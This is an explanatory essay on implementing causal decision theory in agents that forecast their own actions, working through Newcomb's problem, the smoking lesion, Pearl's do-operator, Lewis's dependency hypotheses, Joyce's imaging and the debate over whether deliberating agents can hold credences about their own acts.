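# Implementing causal decision theory in agents that predict their own actions

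## What causal decision theory says and where self-prediction enters

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT), which holds that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence. The two theories usually recommend the same act. Their recommendations differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, for instance when somebody has predicted the act and arranged the payoffs accordingly. CDT is the prevailing view among people who distinguish the two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

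Most of this literature is about people deliberating. A person told to weigh the effects of her act can work out for herself what her options are, when she is choosing and which movements are hers, but a programmer has to specify all of this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) points out that much AI research avoids the difficulty by treating the agent as separate from its environment. The environment then contains no information about the agent beyond the effects of the agent's actions. This is accurate for a chess program but false for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models, because that world can contain copies of the agent's code and forecasts of its next move.

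### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, because she dislikes studying. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She should therefore study, since the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If she used the same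 probability of passing for both options, not studying would have the higher expected value whatever that probability was, because she is better off not having studied whether she passes or fails.

So a lot hangs on what "the probability of passing if she studies" means. EDT reads it as an ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome given act), which is the probability of the outcome and the act together divided by the probability of the act:

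EDT value of act a = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

CDT needs a reading that tracks influence. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the agent spreads its credence over dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its act. The rule is then:

CDT value of act a = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × U(a and K)

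Suppose the student gives credence 0.2 to "I would pass either way", 0.7 to "I would pass only if I studied" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way". Studying leads to a pass under the first two hypotheses, which have a total credence of 0.9, and not studying leads to a pass only under the first, which has 0.2. The sums are therefore again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The two rules agree here because her studying is evidence about her exam result only through its effect on that result.

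The weights P(K) are the agent's unconditional credences in the hypotheses, not its credences given the act, so they are the same for every act. Lewis thought it essential to use unconditional credences, as Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Other philosophers have proposed different formulas for CDT, which give the same recommendations in ordinary cases.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

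A list of dependency hypotheses is an awkward thing to program, and writers with an interest in computation often use a causal graph instead: variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability rule for each variable given its causes. Everitt and colleagues use a graph with three variables. There is a hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses, an act a, and an outcome e. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e. The probability of any combination is the product of three rules:

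P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a given s) × P(e given s and a)

The middle term is the model's account of why the agent acts as it does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator removes it. To compute the results of do(a), one deletes the rule for the act and writes a wherever the act appears in the remaining rules. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the same operation on a system of equations. The change affects everything downstream of the act but leaves everything upstream as it was.

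Put side by side, the two rules differ in one term:

EDT: P(e given a) = sum over s of P(s given a) × P(e given s and a)

CDT: P(e given do(a)) = sum over s of P(s) × P(e given s and a)

When an evidential agent considers an act, it updates its beliefs about the hidden state on that act, while a causal agent leaves those beliefs unchanged. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which argues for a rival to both views, describes the do-operator as severing every correlation between the act and variables the act does not cause. In this small graph, the hidden state serves as a dependency hypothesis because each value of s determines the outcome of each act, or at least the chances of each outcome. If P(s given a) equals P(s) for every act, evidential and causal decision theory cannot disagree.

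### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) first published it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, which is a person or machine whose forecast of the agent's act affects the payoffs, has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and can no longer change what the boxes contain.

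| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% accurate, whichever act the agent goes on to perform, and let utility be proportional to money. An evidential agent is then 99% confident of a full box given that it one-boxes and 1% confident given that it two-boxes:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

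Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by a wide margin, and it would do so with a much worse predictor. Any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

A causal agent has one credence, p, that the opaque box is full, and uses it to evaluate both acts. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that this result requires only that the graph make the act causally independent of the prediction.

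Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who one-box nearly always leave with a million, while people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the one-boxers had better options, not that they made a better choice. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them with business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy even though flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. The chapter also imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Neal, writing in August 2026, still finds no consensus. Someone building a causal agent can leave the dispute open, since both sides accept that CDT, as usually understood, recommends two boxes.

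### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem can make EDT look like the more profitable theory, whereas the smoking lesion problem can make CDT look better. In the standard version of the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more inclined to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, even though smoking does not cause it. An agent who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke. Sjölander remarks that statisticians call this structure confounding, where a common cause produces a correlation between two things that do not affect each other.

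*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, with an 80% credence in cancer given smoking and 20% given not smoking. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, against 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for not smoking, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent assigns cancer the same probability under both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1. Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion in the usual version of this problem with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, because everyone now knows that smoking does cause cancer. They judge a theory by how much utility its followers end up with, and by that test CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly here. A causal decision theorist would reject the test for Newcomb's problem, for the reason given in the example of business-class passengers.

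### Where the agent's own forecast comes in

A program must assign p a number, and in Newcomb's problem that number depends on what the agent expects itself to do.

The opaque box is full if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and the predictor is good at forecasting this agent. An agent that thinks it will probably two-box should therefore think that the box is probably empty. Call the agent's own probability that it will perform a given act its act credence, and let q be its act credence in one-boxing. There are two ways for the box to be full: the agent one-boxes and the forecast is right, or it two-boxes and the forecast is wrong. So

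p = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

An agent that considers both acts equally likely has q = 0.5 and p = 0.5, so the causal value of two-boxing is $501,000. If the agent is instead 99% sure it will two-box, q is 0.01, p is 0.0198, and the causal value of two-boxing is $20,800.

| Act credence in one-boxing (q) | Credence that the box is full (p) | CDT value of one box | CDT value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
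| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | $980,200 | $981,200 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The $1,000 gap is the same in every row, but the values differ by a factor of ninety from top to bottom. EDT's values are the same in every row because the predictor's accuracy fixes P(full given act) directly. It is slightly odd that only the causal agent's valuations depend on its forecast of itself, since the probability of the act appears in the denominator of the evidential formula and nowhere in the causal one. The dependence arises because the do-operator deletes the rule for the act but leaves P(s) in the sum, and a coherent agent's P(s) already reflects what it expects to do.

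The different values can matter even here. Suppose someone offers the agent $100,000 to walk away, and the predictor did not foresee the offer. An agent with even act credences should refuse, since it values two-boxing at $501,000, but an agent with 99% credence in two-boxing should accept. Both agents apply CDT correctly to their beliefs. In other problems, the act credences also change how the original options rank, so the best act depends on which act the agent expects to perform.

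An implementation also has to specify which conditional probability "99% accurate" refers to. Neal defines accuracy as the probability of a correct forecast given the act the agent performs, and the formula for p above relies on that definition. Everitt and colleagues instead use a 99% probability of the matching act given the contents of the box. The two definitions agree when the probability of a full box is 0.5, as it is in Everitt and colleagues' model, but not otherwise. Under the second definition, an agent that is 99% sure it will two-box has to give a full box a probability of exactly 0, and an agent that is any surer has incoherent credences. Under Neal's definition, the agent that is 99% sure has p = 0.0198, and it should give a forecast of one-boxing only a 50% chance of being right.

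The expected-utility formula doesn't help with any of this, because it takes the agent's probabilities as given. *Functional Decision Theory* notes in an aside that its equation for expected utility leaves open how to construct a consistent initial belief state.

### What an implementer has to settle

The designer needs a way to determine the arrows in the graph, so the first questions are what counts as a causal probability and how a program should evaluate one. The next question is whether the agent should have credences about its own acts at all. Some philosophers deny that an agent can predict an act while deliberating about it, and a designer who agrees needs another source for p. An agent that does have these credences will become almost certain that it will not take some of its options, but it must still estimate what they would lead to, with little or no experience of taking them.

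The table above also contains a circular dependency. The agent's choice depends on p, and p depends on what the agent expects to choose, so the program needs a procedure that computes one from the other and eventually stops. While the procedure runs, the agent may notice which option it currently favors, and the designer must decide whether that counts as evidence about the hidden state.

CDT holds the past fixed and lets the future vary, so it needs a moment of decision. A program that computes for an hour, or that chose its policy last week, has no obvious one. (A policy is a rule giving an act for every possible history of acts and observations.) It is also unclear which events are the agent's act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) observes that the graphical version of CDT needs the act to be a single node. If three copies of a program are running, someone has to specify whether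 the node stands for the output of one copy or of all three.

Once those choices are made, we still have to check whether the agent follows causal decision theory. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that it does, because a program that always takes every available box would do the same.

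## Turning "cause" into a function a program can evaluate

A causal agent needs two kinds of probability. It uses its ordinary credences to set betting odds and learn from evidence, but it compares acts by how likely each outcome would be if it performed them. Stalnaker (1980) illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem. An agent that has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, whereas if it had taken one box, it should have bet on finding it. Stalnaker sees no reason for the agent to regret its choice, since taking one box would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the boxes.

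The agent's world model, which assigns probabilities to events, can supply the ordinary credences but not the causal probabilities. Causal decision theorists have proposed several sources for those.

The word "effects" in the definition of CDT is slightly misleading, because CDT considers whether an act makes a difference to the outcome, not whether it is the cause of the outcome. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls this relation causal influence and discusses a man who wants a window broken and sees somebody else's rock already flying towards it. If he throws a rock too, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, so his throw will be the cause of the breakage. But the window will break whether or not he throws, and throwing takes effort, so CDT recommends that he do nothing. A programmer implementing CDT therefore doesn't have to solve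 the harder problem of deciding which of several events counts as the cause.

### Probabilities of counterfactuals

The oldest version of CDT uses sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen", which philosophers call counterfactuals. Stalnaker suggested it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it. If a > o stands for the counterfactual, the rule is:

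CDT value of act a = sum over outcomes o of P(a > o) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box would be full if the agent took one box equals the unconditional probability that it is full, so the rule recommends taking both boxes.

That step depends on how one reads the counterfactual. Suppose an agent has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and received $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear "if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would be a millionaire" as true, but can also hear "if you had taken one box, the opaque box would still have been empty" as true. CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence. But a program can't hold those things fixed unless it already knows what the act influences. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that counterfactuals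 sometimes fail to track causal relations. Admirers of Gibbard and Harper's approach would then have to accept a theory much closer to EDT than it looks, or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

The rule also fails when no counterfactual about an act's outcome is true. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, and each has probability zero. The sum is then zero, the same as for declining the bet, so the rule permits the agent to pay $100 for a chance at $1.

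On the usual account, the counterfactual a > o is true if o happens in the possible world most similar to ours in which the agent does a. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a world that matches the actual one up to the relevant time, departs from it minimally to let the event happen, and then develops under the actual laws. This is close to a procedure for running a simulation, in which a program copies the state of the world, overwrites the act and runs the laws forward, but someone still has to define a minimal departure. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, finds structural problems with both "the most" and "similar" in "the most similar world". Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that merging several respects of similarity into one overall ranking runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits how voters' rankings can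 be merged into a collective ranking. A programmer who adopts this account therefore has to choose a similarity measure without a guarantee that it gives the causal reading in every case.

### Lists of dependency hypotheses

The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals. His version divides the world into factors the agent cannot influence at the time of decision and factors it may influence. Let K be a full specification of the former and C a specification of the latter:

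CDT value of act a = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over C of P(C given K and a) × U(C and K and a)]

The bracket is an ordinary evidential calculation within each K. Lewis's formula, which multiplies P(K) by U(a and K), is the same calculation with the bracket written as a single term. Unlike Skyrms, Lewis built his hypotheses from counterfactuals about objective chances, one for each available act. The coin bet therefore has a value even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. The chance of heads would be 0.5, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

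Both formulas take the list of dependency hypotheses as given. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* explicitly includes them in its definition of a decision situation, which consists of acts, outcomes, dependency hypotheses, credences and utilities. The list can also be very long. Two acts and two outcomes give four possible hypotheses about how the outcome depends on the act, but ten of each give ten billion, even if none of them involve chances.

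A list of the wrong kind gives wrong answers without any warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redescribes Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These are exclusive and cover every case, so a programmer might well enter them as the hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

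These figures are the same as EDT's, although the program used unconditional probabilities, as Lewis's formula requires. The mistake is in the choice of states, which should be factors outside the agent's influence. Once the predictor has made its forecast, the agent's act determines whether the forecast is right. Lewis noticed a worse case, in which each state already fixes the agent's utility, so every act has the same expected utility. The formula works only if somebody has already separated what the act influences from what it doesn't.

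### Imaging

James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* uses a general tool called imaging. Start with a probability for every possible world. To suppose that the agent does a, take each world in which it does something else and move that world's probability to nearby worlds in which it does a. If shift(v, a, w) is the share of world v's probability that moves to world w, then:

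P_a(w) = sum over worlds v of P(v) × shift(v, a, w)

CDT value of act a = sum over worlds w of P_a(w) × U(w)

Conditioning on an act also leaves only worlds in which the agent performs it, but it does so by deleting the other worlds and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The table below shows the difference in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and an agent that considers both acts equally likely. The last two columns give the probabilities after imaging on one-boxing, each with a different shift function.

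| World | Starting probability | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged, keeping the contents of the box | Imaged, keeping the accuracy of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the shift function moves each two-boxing world's probability to the one-boxing world with the same box contents, the box has a 0.5 probability of being full, and the agent two-boxes. If we instead define the nearest world to one with a correct forecast as another with a correct forecast, the probability is 0.99, and the agent one-boxes. Both results come from the same formula. Joyce intends the shift to follow causal relations, so he would reject the second result, but the programmer has to encode those relations in the shift function.

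### How much the versions differ

Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that as a young adherent of the theory he found this view too ecumenical. Armendt says the versions are alike in spirit but differ in philosophically significant ways.

Gallow sets out when these three versions coincide. Joyce's formula reduces to Lewis's if the shifted probabilities are the chances that would hold under each act and the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances. Lewis's reduces to Gibbard and Harper's if each act would lead to a definite outcome. The versions differ when the chances have no definite value. Joyce's example is the chance that, if you had had one more child than you ever will, that child would have become a dentist. Joyce thinks this chance has no value, which is a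 problem for any theory that requires one. His theory requires only that the causal probability lie between two bounds set by the agent's expectations about the chances. Where there are no such chances, the bounds are 0 and 1.

For most decisions a program is likely to face, then, the choice among these formulas matters less than the input they all lack, which is a specific account of causal influence. Gallow writes that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce left this open on purpose, so that people who disagreed about the nature of causal influence could each supply their own account. That made sense for a theory meant to unite philosophers, but a program can't evaluate the formulas until someone supplies one.

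### Is CDT too loosely defined to program?

One can argue that CDT is inadequate as a specification because it gives a programmer nothing definite to implement. It compares acts with a causal probability function, but its theorists disagree on how to construct that function, and none of the proposals above is straightforward to code. The choice of function matters a great deal, since using ordinary conditional probabilities gives EDT. The axioms don't settle the choice either. Joyce's theorem derives expected utility from constraints on an agent's preferences, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia it yields causal or evidential decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

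AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, gets a definite causal function by treating the agent as separate from the world, an assumption that an embedded agent has to give up. Its hypotheses are programs that receive the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. To evaluate an action, AIXI feeds it to every such program and weights the results. No computer could run this in full, but the definition is precise, and one can read it as a form of causal decision theory in which the action always enters the environment from outside. Under some hypotheses, the environment computes the agent's action for itself and ignores the input. Such a hypothesis returns the same rewards whichever action AIXI considers, so it has no effect on the choice.

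Pearl's do-operator is a better way to turn "cause" into something a program can evaluate. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* writes CDT out as a procedure before arguing against it. The program identifies the node for its act, the available acts, and the node for its payoff. It then applies do(a) for each act a, computes the expected payoff, and returns the act with the highest expected payoff.

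The essay applies this to a fortune teller who reliably reads people's destinies from their palms. An agent can pay $10 for surgery that guarantees a good reading. It gets $100 if its destiny is good and $10 if it is bad, and it considers the two equally likely. With the act node set to "surgery", the payoffs are $90 and $0, an average of $45. With it set to "no surgery", they are $100 and $10, an average of $55, so the program declines the surgery. The graph has no arrow from the reading to the destiny, so changing the reading doesn't change the destiny, even though people with good readings usually do well.

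A competent student could code this in an afternoon, so the claim that nobody can implement CDT is too strong. *Causal decision theories* observes that many academic discussions treat the distribution over counterfactuals as simply given, and offers Pearl's models as a formal way to compute it. But Pearl's method takes the causal graph as given instead, and here the programmer supplied it.

An agent may be able to learn the graph from data using statistical methods for inferring causal relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes how to combine these methods with CDT. Each candidate graph, with its probabilities, expresses a dependency hypothesis. The agent applies Lewis's formula to these hypotheses by computing an act's expected utility under each graph and averaging the results, weighted by its credence in each graph.

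Different graphs can fit the same observations. In the smoking example from the previous section, the cancer rates fit a graph in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but they also fit one in which smoking causes cancer. On the lesion graph, smoking is better by 1. On the other graph, CDT gives the same values as EDT, so smoking is worse by 5. If r is the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer, the advantage of smoking is (1 − r) × 1 − r × 5 = 1 − 6r, so the agent should smoke if r is below one sixth and abstain if it is above. More data of the same kind will not change r, but an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke would.

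People who agree on every observation can still disagree about the graph. Most causal decision theorists draw Newcomb's problem with no arrow from the act to the prediction. Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 model separates the decision from its execution, and he argues that CDT applied to this model recommends taking one box. A program that applies the same do-operator to both graphs would therefore take two boxes with the first and one box with the second.

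Simplifying the graph can also remove information the agent needs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation to choose than others. A graph that represents the act as a single node may leave out the transistors, and so fail to show that a certain line of thought would melt the machine. According to the paper, graphical models could plausibly handle such cases, but it is not yet obvious how.

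The argument from looseness therefore still holds in a narrower form. CDT is an algorithm once it has a causal graph, but it doesn't produce the graph, so the instruction "implement CDT" is incomplete until someone specifies where the graph comes from.

### Separating the decision theory from the agent's model

Sjölander writes CDT as structural equations, which make the missing input easier to see. Each variable's equation determines its value from its causes and an error term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. An agent is one setting of all the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such settings.

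Sjölander complains that the usual definition of a CDT agent, as one that performs the act with the highest expected U(a), doesn't say whose expectation it is. Philosophers describe it as subjective and then write it in the same notation as an objective one. He adds two variables to the equations. D is the decision theory the agent follows, and M is the agent's own model of the world, including the equations it is part of. The rule becomes:

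If D = CDT and M = m, then A := the act a with the highest E(U(a); m)

Here A is the act, U(a) is the utility the agent would get if something set its act to a, and m indicates that the expectation is taken under the agent's model.

The old notation could not distinguish an agent that follows a bad rule from one that follows a good rule with false beliefs. If a CDT agent loses money because its graph is missing an arrow, the fault is in its model, M. Separating M from the decision theory, D, also gives the calculation a direction, since the model exists before the act and causes it. It also lets one intervene on D itself and ask how well people would do if something made them all follow a given theory. Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who could promote a theory through education. A programmer deciding which theory to install is in much the same position.

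In his equations for Newcomb's problem, G stands for whatever else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the agent two-boxes. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, and leaving out the error terms:

Y := a function of G and D

A := a function of D, M and G

U := x × A + z × (1 − Y)

The act A does not appear in the equation for the prediction Y, so setting A to 1 adds x and changes nothing else. An agent with D = CDT and a correct model therefore takes both boxes. But a predictor might pick up signs of how the agent makes decisions, so D does appear in the equation for Y, and changing the agent's decision theory can change the prediction.

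Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when one switches the population from EDT to CDT. If EDT agents one-box, the switch gains x from the transparent box and loses z × Δ from the opaque one:

Average gain from CDT over EDT = x − z × Δ

CDT outperforms EDT when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is 0 and CDT agents average $1,000 more than EDT agents. At Δ = 0.01 they average $9,000 less, and if the decision theory fully determines the forecast, they average $999,000 less.

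An EDT agent one-boxes if the predictor forecasts two-boxing more often for actual two-boxers than for actual one-boxers, by a margin above x/z. This margin is a correlation, whereas Δ is a causal effect, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one-boxers and two-boxers differ so much in education that a predictor can be 99% accurate from school records alone. The margin is 0.98, so EDT agents take one box. If they all switched to CDT, their school records, and therefore the predictions, would stay the same, and each agent would be $1,000 richer. If the predictor instead reads the agent's source code, the programmer's choice of D can affect the forecast, because D is part of that code.

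For this result, Sjölander assumes that the agents' models are correct and that two theories which always recommend the same act get the same forecasts. He also considers theories that randomise. If a theory two-boxes with probability p and the predictor then forecasts two-boxing with probability q(p), an intermediate p can be best where the slope of q equals x/z. For example, if q(p) = p², the best p is 0.0005, and the agent averages 25 cents more than by always taking one box. If q(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere and the agent should never two-box.

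These figures rank theories by what happens when someone installs them. They give a CDT agent already facing the boxes no reason to leave the $1,000, because by then it can change A but not D. Whether an agent should ever treat its own D as changeable depends on when the decision takes place. The equations also don't settle which graph is correct. Sjölander includes the arrow from D to Y because he reads the problem that way, and without it CDT would win whatever the stakes.

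### Averages and individuals

In Sjölander's definition, E(U(a)) is an average over the whole population of agents, which he himself objects to. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 40% get the reverse. CDT agents with correct models of the population will all smoke, for an average utility of 0.6. He proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own expected U(a). With correct models, everyone picks the act that suits them and the average is 1. Sjölander proves that, given correct models, this theory is optimal whenever the decision theory affects utility only through the act. That condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where agents using personal decision theory take both boxes, as CDT agents do.

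The objection is fair against his formula but probably not against Lewis's. Lewis's dependency hypotheses concern one agent and its own acts, so the credences in Lewis's formula were never about an average person. Sjölander suspects that some authors always meant CDT in the personal sense, though he found no clear statement of this.

A program will usually be somewhere between the two. A correct personal model, as he defines it, gives the exact utility of every act for this particular agent, and a program is unlikely to have one. But it can condition on the facts it has about itself. If a test could tell the smokers which group they belong to with 80% accuracy, agents who followed the test would average 0.8. In Newcomb's problem, the most informative such fact is the agent's own decision theory. An agent whose model contains D = CDT, together with the rule that D stands for, can work out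 that it will take both boxes before it has finished comparing its options.

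## Should the agent hold probabilities for its own actions?

An agent that works out it will take both boxes has an act credence close to 1 for that act. Some philosophers think a rational agent can't have such a credence while it is still choosing. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn had already argued in 1977 that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about at will.

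Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. On the weak version, an agent gives none of its current options a probability of 0 or 1, while on the strong version it gives them no probabilities at all. Both versions allow other people to predict the agent, and Levi also lets the agent predict its own later choices.

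The strong thesis has consequences for more than acts. Let E be any event that the agent considers more likely if it does A than if it doesn't. Rabinowicz notes that the agent's other probabilities then fix its act credence:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not A)]

If A is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and E is a full box, this is the earlier equation for p solved for q: q = (p − 0.01) / 0.98. An agent that considers the box 50% likely to be full is therefore committed to a credence of 0.5 that it will one-box, even if its model doesn't include that number explicitly. An agent that can't have a credence q can't have p unless it gives up its belief about the predictor's accuracy.

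Some writers say that an agent can't hold credences about its own acts while it is choosing, some that holding them is irrational, and some only that they are useless. An answer to one of these claims may not answer the others.

### Betting on one's own act

The argument that act credences can't exist starts from the usual way of measuring a credence, which is by the agent's betting rate. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet at $90, and the bet pays $200 if it rains, then the agent's betting rate for rain, and therefore its credence, is 90/200, or 0.45.

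Spohn applies this test to an act. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4 units of utility, and someone offers it a bet on its doing A. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the agent gains 5 by betting and then doing A, which outweighs the 4 it gives up. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so the agent should decline. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases, so the agent's willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the ratio. This means no betting rate can serve as its credence. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) explains that a bet on one's own act just adds a reward to the act, so the agent's response is evidence of its preferences but not of what it expects to do.

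Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent's betting rate on the act it prefers is always 1. Suppose the agent strictly prefers *a* to *b* and can buy a bet that pays S if it does *a*. It can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. At any price up to S, it loses nothing by taking the bet and doing *a*, so its fair price is S and its betting rate is 1. It must therefore be certain that it will do *a*. Levi also holds that an option is not available to an agent that is certain it won't take it. Only *a* is then available, so a rule for choosing the best available option has nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has credences about its own acts.

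Rabinowicz finds a gap in both arguments. Spohn's agent should take the bet only if it is sure that it would then do A, and betting on an act is different from deciding to do it. If the agent is sure because it knows that it is rational, it is also sure which options it will reject, which contradicts the weak thesis. Levi shows that the agent would take the bet and do the act together, but not that it would take the bet considered alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that his agent controls both the bet and the act, so such doubts don't arise. He says that a bet considered alone would belong to a situation in which the agent isn't choosing.

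Levi seems right about his own scenario, but it shows only that some bets can't measure belief. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines holding a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally confident that he will sleep, but with that bet he would lie awake worrying. That doesn't mean he has no credence about sleeping. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, treat such interference as a general problem for identifying degrees of belief with betting rates.

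Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would work in principle. The agent promises to buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. The promise gives it no motive to do or avoid A. If its credence in A is 0.45 and the prize is 200, both sides of the bet are worth 0 at a price of 90. At a price of 100, the buyer's side is worth −10. An agent that guards against the worse side will therefore accept only a price of 90, which reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that agents rarely know so little about what the other party will demand.

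A programmer has less trouble measuring an agent's probabilities for its own actions, because the numbers are stored in the program's memory. Whether those numbers count as credences depends on how the rest of the program uses them.

### Do act credences have a use?

Spohn's second argument is that an agent chooses the act it likes best, given what it believes each act would lead to, and the act's probability plays no part in that choice. Levi's view by 2007 is close to this, and much weaker than the slogan suggests. He grants that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its options, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" and insists that the agent must not use them to compute expected values.

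Levi thinks that denying agents probabilities for their own choices is enough to undermine CDT. He describes the predictor in Newcomb's problem by the probability of each choice given the forecast. To get the probability of each forecast given the choice, one also needs unconditional probabilities for the forecasts. Combined with the predictor's conditional probabilities, these fix the agent's probabilities for its own choices. If the agent can't have probabilities for its choices, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and CDT loses the cases that distinguish it from its rivals.

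James Joyce's first reply to Levi is that CDT doesn't force an agent to predict itself. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses Lewis's formula, which doesn't include the agent's credences about its own acts. This is a good reply in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can choose two boxes without knowing p.

Other problems are less convenient. Hájek points out that if an agent's acts are correlated with the dependency hypotheses, an agent without act credences can't have credences in those hypotheses, and so can't compute causal expected utilities. Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus" is such a case. Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. Let the forecast be 99% accurate, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let r be the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo. The probability that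 Death is in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98r, so:

CDT value of Aleppo = 0.99 − 0.98r

CDT value of Damascus = 0.01 + 0.98r

Aleppo is better if r is below 0.5 and Damascus is better if r is above it, so CDT can't recommend either city without a value for r. Joyce's reply is therefore correct about the formula, but a program that used the formula here would still need an act credence.

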